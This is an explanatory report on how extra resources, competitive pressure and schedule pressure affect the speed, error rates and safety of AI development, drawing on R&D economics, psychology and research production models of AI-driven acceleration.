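# How competitive pressure and resources affect speed, errors and safety in AI development

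## What do speed, error and safety mean in a development project?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete to release the most capable models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, building a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. This pays for data, specialised staff and compute, which is the chips and chip time that developers use to train, test and serve models.

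If one of these companies raised much more money, or learned that a rival had nearly caught up, common sense would suggest several different effects on its pace, the mistakes in its work and the harm its models may do. More money ought to pay for work that is both faster and more careful. A close rival ought to make people hurry and so make more mistakes, though it may also expose a company's mistakes and shame it into fixing them. Much of the evidence comes from outside AI, in fields as different as drug review and spaceflight, and researchers in those fields use "speed", "error" and "safety" to mean different things.

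### Speed, error and safety

Speed commonly means either output per month, such as papers, releases or lines of code, or the time a team takes to reach a result of a given quality. The second meaning is the one that matters in a race. A team that ships an update every fortnight may still need until December to build what a competitor that releases less often finishes in June. Quality has to be held fixed in this comparison because any team can finish sooner by delivering less. A good deal of research measures output instead because it is much easier to count.

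An error is a defect in the work, whether or not anyone has found it. It may be a bug, a mislabelled dataset, a badly designed test or a wrong conclusion. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that its existing pre-release tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access to the model. The number of known errors therefore depends partly on how hard people looked, so a rushed team that cuts its testing can report fewer errors while making more.

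*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines safety as the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A graded measure, which considers how likely harm is and how large it would be, is more useful for comparing projects. AI companies already use a similar measure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes estimates of the "severity and probability of harm" from risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

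Errors and safety can change separately, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of a company's releases contains ten defects. One defect in ten causes an incident, and each incident does one unit of harm, so the company should expect one unit of harm per release.

| | Defects | Chance that each causes an incident | Harm per incident | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 1 |
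| Hastier work, extra safeguard | 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 | 1 |
| More careful work, riskier use | 5 | 1 in 10 | 4 | 2 |

In the middle row, haste doubles the defects, but a new safeguard catches half of the incidents they would have caused, so safety stays the same. In the last row, the company halves its defects but then lets customers connect the model to systems where a mistake does four times as much harm, so the product becomes more dangerous.

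The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its Second Key Update, describes a strategy of defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, at release and in later monitoring to limit the damage if any one fails. The strategy works best when the safeguards fail independently, but they may not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, recall an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. Haste could similarly weaken several safeguards at once if it led an AI company to cut back testing and monitoring at the same time.

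In the opposite case, every part works and the system still fails. The legs of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, as expected. The onboard software interpreted these signals as touchdown, as specified, and shut off the engines too early, so the craft crashed. Leveson points out that neither the legs nor the software had failed in the engineering sense, since both met their requirements. The defect lay in the design, which had not allowed for how the two would interact, so a count of faulty components would have missed it.

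### Three causes that people call "the race"

More resources, more rivals and less time can each occur without the others, although talk of an AI race usually combines them. A government laboratory may get a larger budget when it has no competitors. A start-up may face a new competitor without getting more money. A team may also have an impossible deadline simply because a manager underestimated the work.

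Competitive pressure is a developer's incentive to move sooner because it gains from being ahead of rivals or loses from being behind. Schedule pressure is having less time than people think the task needs, whatever the reason. Competitive pressure leads to schedule pressure only if managers respond by bringing dates forward. They might instead hire, move chips from other work, drop a feature, or look for customers the rival does not serve. Money relieves schedule pressure when it buys help the team can use, and adds to it when investors expect a launch by a set date.

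The remedy depends on what causes the errors. If the cause is lack of time, a later deadline or more testers may fix them. But if the cause is that the winner takes most of the reward, the company may spend any extra money on going even faster.

### Where a developer can save time

Developers build a frontier model in several overlapping stages. They first collect and clean the data, then pre-train the model. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A developer with more chips can try several designs at once or shorten the run, at least until the work can no longer be divided efficiently among them. Without extra chips, a developer can save time only by training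 a smaller model or stopping early.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into something useful. Much of it now consists of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often check the answer. Other tasks need human judgement, which makes post-training labour-intensive. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Artificial training data and automatic scoring speed up each round. Developers can also save time by doing fewer rounds or relaxing the specification, and it is hard to tell from outside the company whether they saved time this way or by making each round faster.

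Evaluation, the testing of what a model can do and how it misbehaves, happens within that loop and again before release. Extra chips let testers run thousands of trials in parallel. They help less with failures that only appear after long use by real people, because extra chips don't shorten the time needed to observe that use. Release also happens in steps, often starting with the company's own staff and then moving to customers. Skipping the early steps costs almost no money, but the company loses the chance to find defects while few people are exposed to them.

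Safety work is spread across this sequence, not left entirely to the end, where a late schedule would cut it first. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that tighter security for the environments in which it trains and tests models had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer in a hurry can therefore gain from reducing protection at nearly every stage.

### The trade-off between speed and accuracy

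Psychologists have studied why haste produces mistakes for more than a century. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the first demonstration of this effect in choices to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and asked which was longer. Henmon sorted the answers by how long they had taken and found an orderly relation between time and accuracy.

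The most widely accepted explanation today comes from wartime statistical work by Abraham Wald and, separately, Alan Turing. Suppose an inspector must accept or reject a batch of goods. The inspector examines items one at a time, updates the odds that the batch is bad after each one, and decides once the odds pass a threshold in either direction. If the threshold is low, the inspector decides quickly but on little evidence, so an unlucky sample can easily lead to the wrong decision. Raising the threshold slows the decision but gives bad luck time to average out.

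Wald's approach can also be used to calculate how much more inspection greater accuracy requires. In the simplest symmetrical case, with even odds at the start and an acceptable error rate *a*, the average number of items the inspector must examine is roughly proportional to (1 − 2*a*) × ln((1 − *a*)/*a*). This expression equals 1.76 for one mistake in ten, 4.50 for one in a hundred, and 6.89 for one in a thousand. So an inspector who normally errs once in a thousand batches, and who cuts inspection time by about a third, will make ten times as many mistakes. The extra mistakes are easy to miss because the inspector still judges 99 batches in 100 correctly.

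Slower decisions are not always better. *Toward a unified view of the speed-accuracy trade-off* (Standage, Wang and colleagues, 2015) notes that an accurate decision does no good if it comes too late. If mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, it may be sensible to set a low threshold for how much evidence a decision needs.

A project can become faster by moving along its speed-accuracy curve or by shifting the whole curve. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* points out that neither speed nor accuracy alone reveals the ability of people in experiments, because each person also chooses how to balance the two. Similarly, a company that skips tests gains speed by giving up accuracy, which is a move along its curve. If it buys better testing tools instead, the curve itself may shift, making the company both faster and more accurate. An earlier deadline by itself mostly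 can't produce such a shift, though more money can in principle.

The analogy with the laboratory is limited, because Henmon's subjects gave an answer and moved on, while engineers can go back and fix their mistakes. The mistakes they miss can also affect later work, and an error made by rushing in the first month can take more time to deal with in the sixth than the rushing saved.

### Pressure that focuses and pressure that hinders

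The trade-off describes what happens when people gather less evidence, but pressure may also change how well they work in the time they have. This effect is usually explained with the Yerkes-Dodson law, which managers know as an inverted U because performance rises with pressure up to a point and then falls.

Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, trained forty mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one, where they got an electric shock. They varied the strength of the shock and the difficulty of telling the boxes apart, and counted how many trials each mouse needed before it stopped making mistakes. When the boxes looked very different, stronger shocks generally led to faster learning, up to the strongest they used, 420 units on their scale. Mice learned fastest at 300 units when the difficulty was medium, and at 195 when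 the boxes looked much alike. The harder the task, the weaker the shock at which learning began to slow. The groups were tiny, with only two mice for each strength of shock on the hardest task.

In *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, Diamond, Campbell and colleagues (2007) describe how later psychologists left out task difficulty and kept a single hump-shaped curve. Diamond and colleagues prefer the original version and cite a later experiment with rats that found the same pattern. They also revive a possible explanation from the psychologist Easterbrook, who argued that strong emotion narrows what an animal or person pays attention to. Narrower attention helps with a task that depends on one signal but hurts with a task that depends on many. If this applies to engineering, pressure should do little harm to someone fixing a known bug, but more to someone who has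 to notice that two components that work on their own will interact badly.

That assumption is doubtful. In *From law to folklore*, Corbett (2015) reviewed the law as managers use it and concluded that it "has no basis in empirical fact". This seems too strong for the animal research, but it seems a fair warning to anyone who hopes to find the right amount of stress for a team of programmers, because nobody has a common scale for comparing the stress of an electric shock with that of a deadline.

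A more recent idea is that the kind of pressure matters as well as the amount. *A Review of the Challenge-Hindrance Stress Model* (Horan, Nakahara and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of stressor. Challenge stressors, such as heavy workloads and approaching deadlines, are tiring but also energising, and offer a chance to achieve or learn something. Hindrance stressors, such as interruptions, poor equipment, unclear roles and red tape, get in the way without offering these benefits. Which kind a stressor is depends largely on how a person sees the situation, and the review cites work in which employees judged time pressure to be a challenge and a hindrance about equally. A launch date may motivate an engineer who has the tools to meet it, but be only a hindrance to a colleague who is still waiting for chips.

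### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Comparing projects with and without competitors does not isolate the effect of competition, because important problems attract more rivals and money and are also harder. If crowded fields contain more errors, the cause may be rivalry or the difficulty of the problems. This confounding can also make competition look more beneficial than it is, since a promising project attracts competitors and would have moved quickly without them.

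Important work also gets more scrutiny, so people find more of its errors. And causation can run backwards, when defects put a project behind schedule and its team then comes under time pressure. The most informative evidence therefore comes from cases in which the budget, the competition or the deadline changed for reasons unrelated to the work itself.

Accident records have a different weakness, because investigators study disasters far more closely than rushed projects that ended well. They might find schedule pressure behind sixteen of twenty accidents, for example, but this would not show that pressure made accidents more likely if four-fifths of all projects in the industry ran under the same pressure. Dulac and colleagues therefore argue that a fair comparison of safety needs accident rates for a particular activity over a common period. They add that people judge operators by outcome,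 praising a departure from procedure that averts an accident and blaming one that ends badly.

Admired successes mislead in the same way. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) mentions the Apollo 13 ground crew as a team that excelled under extreme time pressure, but the crew became famous because the astronauts came home.

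## Does more money or staff make a project finish sooner?

Spending more money can usually make a project finish sooner. But each further month saved costs more than the last, and at some point no amount of money will shorten the project further. This is the standard view in the economics of research and development (R&D), and it seems right for projects that are already moving fast. Many slow projects, though, could finish sooner and also cost less.

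### The time-cost trade-off

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, traces the standard view to a 1962 book on American weapons programmes, which Scherer wrote with a fellow economist, Merton Peck. They drew a curve relating a project's cost to its expected duration. Along the efficient part of the curve, a shorter project costs more, and the curve gets steeper as the time gets shorter. This formula gives a curve of that kind:

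C = V × exp(φ / (t/α − 1))

Here C is the cost, t is the planned duration, and α is the shortest possible duration, whatever the budget. V is the cost that the project approaches as t gets longer, and φ determines how sharply the cost rises as t gets shorter. As t falls towards α, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the cost grows without limit.

Suppose α is 20 months, V is $100 million and φ is 0.1. The last column below gives the time-cost elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises when a manager cuts the duration by one percent.

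| Duration | Cost | Time-cost elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 40 months | $111 million | 0.2 |
| 30 months | $122 million | 0.6 |
| 25 months | $149 million | 2.0 |
| 22 months | $272 million | 11.0 |

Shortening the schedule from 40 months to 30 costs a little over $1 million per month saved, while shortening it from 25 months to 22 costs about $41 million per month saved.

How fast a project should go depends on how much finishing sooner is worth. Scherer treats a completed project as the start of a stream of benefits, so a month's delay loses a month of benefits. It is worth shortening the project until saving another month would cost more than that month's benefits. In the invented project, the best duration is about 27 months if a month is worth $5 million, and about 23 months if a close rival raises that value to $40 million. An eightfold increase in the value of a month therefore shortens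 the project by only about four months and adds roughly $60 million to its cost.

### How much does a month cost?

*The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) studied the shape of the curve relating duration to cost for 29 product innovations. It used managers' estimates to calculate the most profitable durations for the projects and compared these with the actual durations. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (Teece, 1977) estimated the curve for 20 projects that set up factories abroad using American technology. Cutting the duration by one percent raised the cost by a larger percentage when nobody had used the technology commercially before, and also for large projects and large firms. A literature review, *The time-cost tradeoff in Research and Development* (Graves, 1989), reported that cutting the duration by one percent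 may add one to two percent to the cost.

If a $100 million project has an elasticity of 1.5, the middle of Graves's range, cutting its duration by 10% would add $15 million to its cost by simple multiplication, or about $17 million if the increase is compounded over ten small cuts. A second 10% cut would bring the project's total cost to about $137 million. Across the whole range of one to two, the first cut would add between $11 million and $23 million. These estimates assume that the elasticity stays constant, so they are too low for a project close to its minimum time.

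These estimates are less reliable than their precision suggests. No firm runs the same project twice at different speeds, so much of this research relied on asking managers what a project would have cost at a faster or slower pace. Managers may know their projects well, but they also have a motive to believe that their schedule was sensible and that going faster would have been expensive.

### When faster projects are also cheaper

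In *Time Compression (Dis)economies*, Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018) studied 459 oil and gas investment projects around the world between 1997 and 2010. They found that about 88% of the projects would have cost less if they had been completed faster. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million. Only 12% of the projects showed the trade-off that older studies describe.

Both results can be correct if the full curve is U-shaped. Offices, hired equipment and supervisors cost money for as long as a project lasts, so speeding up a slow project can save both time and money. Peck and Scherer had included a stretch where this happens in their drawing of the curve. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, went further and insisted to them that the quickest approach was always the cheapest. The projects in the older studies may already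 have been close to their minimum time, while most of the oil and gas projects were probably far from theirs.

Some of those projects may also have been badly run, so that they cost more than necessary at any speed. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found that firms shortened projects more efficiently if they were larger, had more experienced managers, invested more in R&D, or worked in richer and more stable countries. This may explain why Teece found higher elasticities in large firms, since a firm that has already removed its slack has to pay for any further speed.

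Luck is another possible explanation. A project that runs into bad ground or a hostile government becomes both late and expensive, so comparing it with luckier projects would make speed look cheaper than it is. Even if luck explains part of the result, 88% is large enough to cast doubt on the assumption that a company's current schedule is the cheapest one available. A company whose schedule isn't the cheapest may need better management more than a bigger budget.

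### Adding people

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This became known as Brooks's law.

Adding staff doesn't always make a project finish sooner, partly because the people doing the work have to train the newcomers. Suppose five programmers have 15 person-months of work left, which would take them three months, and their manager adds three people. If one of the five spends a month training the newcomers, the other four complete four person-months of work in that time. All eight then finish the remaining 11 in about 1.4 months, so the project takes 2.4 months instead of three. But if training occupies two of the five for two months, the project takes 3.1 months, slightly longer than it would have without the new staff. The company pays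 for 19 person-months in the first case and 25 in the second, instead of 15.

Larger teams also spend more time communicating. If each of *n* people has to coordinate with everyone else, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten people, 190 for twenty and 435 for thirty. If everyone works 40 hours a week and spends one hour coordinating with each colleague, a team of ten has a total of 310 hours a week left for other work. A team of twenty has 420, but a team of thirty has only 330.

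Managers limit the number of pairs who need to talk by dividing the work among teams. Thirty people in six teams of five have 60 pairs within the teams and 15 between the six team leaders, for a total of 75. But most people then no longer talk to those in other teams, so they may not notice that their parts don't fit together. Dividing the work is also harder halfway through a project, when the existing staff have already settled who does what.

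Later tests support Brooks's reasoning better than they support the law itself. In 1989 Tarek Abdel-Hamid simulated the staffing of a software project and found that adding people late always raised its cost but did not always delay it. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, a 2016 study by Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer of 58 open-source projects, which accept code from volunteers, found that output per developer fell as teams grew. Didier Sornette and colleagues had earlier reported the opposite, that output rose faster than the number of active contributors. Volunteers come and go as they like, so it is hard to draw a firm conclusion from them. A burst of interesting work may attract contributors rather than result from them, and a mature project may collect many people who each make one small fix.

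### Overlapping the steps

A manager can also start one step before the previous one has ended. Suppose design takes ten months and construction another ten. If the builders start after six months, the project can finish in 16 months instead of 20. But if the last four months of design change the plans so much that the builders have to start again, the project takes 20 months anyway, and the company has paid for four months of useless construction.

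The risk depends on how much the designers still have to learn. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962) draws mainly on about fifty case studies of military projects, written by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Klein contrasts these projects with bridges, which engineers seldom have to redesign during construction. Of six fighter planes, four ended up with different engines than planned, three ended up with different electronics, and five needed extensive changes to the airframe. The radars used principles that engineers had understood for years, yet in ten of twelve programmes, development cost several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it. Most of the problems were with reliability, and engineers found them largely by running the equipment until it broke.

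This fits Teece's finding that rushing a project adds more to its cost when the technology is untried. It may also explain why the oil and gas projects look so different. If they were more like bridges than fighter planes, starting a step early would have wasted less work.

### Trying several approaches at once

When nobody knows which approach will work, a team can try several at the same time. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) gives the example of ten approaches that each have a 20% chance of success, so the chance that at least one works is 89%. Suppose each attempt takes a year and costs $1 million. A team that tries all ten at once finishes in a year and spends $10 million, while a team that tries them one after another can stop at the first success. The averages below follow from Scherer's formulas and include the cases in which all ten fail.

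| Approaches tried at once | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 years | $4.5 million |
| 2 | 2.5 years | $5.0 million |
| 5 | 1.3 years | $6.6 million |
| 10 | 1 year | $10 million |

Trying two approaches at a time instead of one saves two years and costs an extra half a million dollars. Going from five to ten saves four months and costs another $3.4 million. This is the same curve as at the start of this section, even though training and communication cause no problems here. The extra money goes to attempts that turn out to be unnecessary. A team that tries everything at once also can't use what it learns from one failure to improve the next attempt.

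Building a second prototype in parallel can sometimes pay for itself, as the economist Richard Nelson showed in 1961 with a hypothetical fighter plane. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to complete. Otherwise it reveals a poor one, which takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the project costs $90 million and takes 58 months on average. With two, it costs $88 million and takes 50.8 months, because the chance of finding a good design is higher. A third prototype saves about four more months but raises the cost to roughly $91 million.

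Scherer replied that Nelson had left out the option of building prototypes one at a time. The air force could build one, drop it if the design is poor and try another, stopping at the third. This costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of Nelson's options, but takes 65.7 months. A buyer who is willing to wait therefore faces a tradeoff between time and cost again.

All these calculations depend on one approach being able to succeed where another fails. Scherer warned that approaches within a single organisation tend to stay within a narrow range favoured by its leading professionals. If ten teams share the same wrong idea, they are little better than one, so the number of teams is a poor measure of how well a company has protected itself against one approach failing.

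### The Manhattan Project

The best-known case of pursuing several approaches in parallel is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. A bomb needed either plutonium, which had to be made in a reactor, or uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that had to be separated from the rest. Scientists were considering three ways to separate it: gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and electromagnetic separation. The Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices* recounts that a review in May 1942 found no front runner and recommended pushing all three methods and the reactor towards full production as fast as possible. According to Scherer, officials at the time expected each approach to cost about $100 million.

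In November the project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge. They moved the other three methods to full scale without building pilot plants first, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, so they were overlapping steps as well as running approaches in parallel. Electromagnetic separation was nearly dropped the next month. According to the Department of Energy, it was included reluctantly in the report to President Roosevelt, at the insistence of James Conant, one of the scientists overseeing the programme.

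The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from electromagnetic separation combined with gaseous diffusion. The centrifuge, which had seemed one of the two best methods in December 1941, proved intractable. A planner who had backed only one method could easily have picked the wrong one, and the methods that survived were useful in combination as well as being alternatives to each other.

The programme was extremely expensive. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives these estimates of spending up to the end of 1945:

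- gaseous diffusion plant: $512 million
- electromagnetic plant: $478 million
- Hanford, the plutonium site: $390 million
- a smaller plant using a further method, thermal diffusion: $16 million

The Manhattan Project report that Roosevelt approved in December 1942 itemised $0.5 billion in costs, and the Department of Energy puts the eventual total at more than $2 billion. It is hard to say how much of the increase came from hurrying, because the first estimates might have been too low at any pace. But the war made delay so dangerous that paying for several approaches could still make sense, much as it did in 2020 for governments that backed several COVID-19 vaccines.

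### Does sudden funding buy research or higher pay?

A single firm can usually hire at the going wage. But when a government or a whole industry raises its spending at once, employers compete for the same people, and some of the new money goes to higher pay instead of more staff. If a laboratory spends its whole budget on salaries, and the budget rises by 10% while salaries rise by 4%, it can employ less than 6% more staff.

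*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) argued that much of any increase in R&D spending raises scientists' pay instead of producing more research. Most R&D spending goes on salaries, and the supply of scientists responds little to higher pay. In American wage data, federal R&D spending raised scientists' pay significantly, above all in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Conventional estimates of how well R&D policy works may therefore be 30 to 50% too high. Firms with no government money also have to pay their scientists more, so public funding can displace private research. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column on these findings, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such increase, which makes a general rise in engineers' pay a less likely explanation.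 The limited supply of scientists should matter less where a company can buy compute or use AI systems in place of some staff.

Later evidence from the Netherlands supports the same conclusion. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2013) studied firms between 1997 and 2004, while the rules of a tax incentive were changing. When the share of R&D pay that the scheme covered rose by 10%, R&D wages rose by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. If higher pay had soon drawn enough new people into research, the long-run increase should have been smaller than the short-run one.

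Between 1998 and 2003, Congress roughly doubled the annual budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. This offers a test of how a sudden increase in funding affects research itself. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, calculate that the budget rose 76% after general inflation, but only 66% after allowing for the faster-rising costs of biomedical research. Higher prices therefore absorbed some of the increase, but most of it remained.

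It is less clear what the rest of the money bought. Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the doubling raised scientific output, and they cite a count in which biomedical publications from American laboratories kept growing at a steady rate. They also cite a comparison, covering 1980 to 2000, of scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with others who narrowly missed one. The winners published only slightly more, though the difference was larger for younger scientists. The doubling may still have improved the quality of research or prevented a slowdown, and Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it.

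The money did bring in more researchers. The number of postdocs (researchers on temporary posts after their doctorates) rose quickly, while the number of scientists leading laboratories barely changed. Much of the increase came from foreign-born researchers, about half of whom had trained outside the United States, so the supply of scientists was less fixed than Goolsbee's argument implies. The budget then stopped growing, and by 2007 it could buy about 11% less biomedical research. The success rate for first-time grant applicants fell from 20.5% in 2003 to 14.7% in 2006, just as the people trained during the boom were seeking their own grants.

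Freeman and Van Reenen blame the pace of the increase more than its size. They argue that opening five laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption grows with the square of the number opened each year, opening five in one year causes 25 units of disruption, while opening one a year for five years causes five units in total. Slower growth would have wasted less, but a developer trying to beat a rival may not have time to spread out its growth.

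## How much do extra compute, researchers and AI labour speed up AI research?

An AI developer that wants to grow quickly can hire more researchers, rent chips to run more experiments, or use AI systems to write code and analyse results. How much this speeds up its research depends on how well these inputs combine and how hard the remaining problems are. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output.

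### The research production function

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

Improvement in A per year = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, meaning its methods for building and training models. F is research effort, which combines people and compute, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. One way to measure A is by how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700, halving it about every nine months.

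The exponent φ describes whether ideas get harder to find. If φ is 1, a constant effort improves the algorithms by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0.5, that percentage halves by the time the algorithms are four times as good. Ideas probably get harder to find, because each one can be discovered only once. Researchers have already made some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so those industries need ever more research to keep growing at the same rate.

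The parallelisation penalty, λ, accounts for people duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by about 41% (a factor of √2), so a result that would have taken 12 months takes about eight and a half, whatever the value of φ. But the company pays for twice the effort during that time, so the result costs 41% more. In general, if cost is proportional to effort, the time-cost elasticity is 1/λ − 1. A λ between a third and a half therefore matches the range of one to two that Graves reported for R&D projects.

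### Can researchers replace chips?

Whitfill and Wu calculate research effort from research compute, K, and labour, L:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for missing compute, for example when good researchers pick better experiments or learn as much from smaller ones. If σ is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually limits progress, because testing each idea still takes many chips. When σ is close to zero, researchers and chips are like drivers and lorries, and doubling one without the other adds almost nothing.

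The table below shows how the pace of research changes when a company adds labour but no compute, if λ is 0.5 and the two inputs start out equally important.

| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.21 times the pace | 2.15 | 5.95 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.78 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Doubling the labour speeds up research by 21% in the first row and 15% in the third, so a company could easily double its staff without learning which row described its research. With a hundred times the labour, the difference between the rows is much larger. No company can hire a hundred times as many good researchers, but it might be able to run that many AI systems, so σ matters much more for AI labour than for ordinary hiring.

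### What the companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek) used staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method assumes that a company does its research as cheaply as it can, so it should use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The size of that shift gives σ. For example, if relative wages rise by 1% and the company uses 2% more compute per employee, σ is about 2.

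Two analyses of the same data gave opposite answers. The first estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that researchers could easily replace compute, while the second estimated it at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would make extra researchers nearly useless without extra compute.

The analyses disagree because they measure compute differently. The first uses the raw amount. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one. If the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest models come to need a hundred times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much.

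In the period studied, compute took up a growing share of companies' spending compared with wages. How to interpret this depends on how compute is measured. Raw compute had become cheaper, so by that measure the shift is consistent with compute being able to stand in for staff. But experiments had become more expensive, so if compute is measured in experiments, the shift is consistent with companies being unable to do without it.

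Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they use for training, a ratio that comes from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the second analysis, where the number of near-frontier experiments is the ratio of research compute to training compute. The assumption makes that number the same for every company in every year, so the data can't show whether companies ran fewer experiments as the price went up, which is what σ is meant to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

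The other data are also rough. The staff numbers include people in operations and product teams, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The first analysis has better data but fails a simple check. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but doing so changed it completely. It would be reasonable to plan for any σ between zero and about three.

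### AI systems as researchers

Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems had contributed no research labour before 2025. Once they do contribute, better algorithms can let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which can then find still better algorithms. People call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about how much of the work AI has to do before the term applies.

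A feedback loop leads to runaway growth only under some conditions. Suppose AI can fully replace a human researcher, φ is 0.6 and λ is 0.5, and a company has a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, doubling the quality of the algorithms eventually multiplies their yearly improvement by 2 to the power of φ + λ, or about 2.14. Because improvement more than doubles when quality doubles, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of research compute limits what any number of AI researchers can do, and progress accelerates without limit only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a high φ implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off runaway growth.

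Because AI can currently do only some research tasks, Tadepalli separates capability, the share of tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the work it does per unit of compute. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and has enough chips to do unlimited work on them. Human researchers can then all move to the other half and do twice as much of it. If extra work on one task cannot make up for a lack of another, research capacity can only double. Tadepalli assumes some substitution between tasks (σ = 0.61), which raises the limit to about six times the original capacity.

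Greater efficiency can't raise this limit, because only people can do the remaining tasks. Greater capability raises it, but the company can't get near the new limit if it has too few chips to run the AI systems. Acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough, which in Tadepalli's calibration means a score above 1 for each. Capability scores 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency scores 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations. That figure mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves, since published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, a problem suggested by Whitfill and Wu's second analysis.

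Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many tests on one scale. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% per point since coding agents came into use, though this figure seems to be rising. Below 15%, research can still go faster than before, but it would need growing amounts of compute or staff to keep accelerating.

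### From more code to faster progress

Companies often report how much more code they write with AI, which is easy to count but hard to convert into a research speedup. A researcher might spend half the week coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If every experiment needs both kinds of work in the same proportion, even instant coding could only double the number of experiments, and the amount of code would double too.

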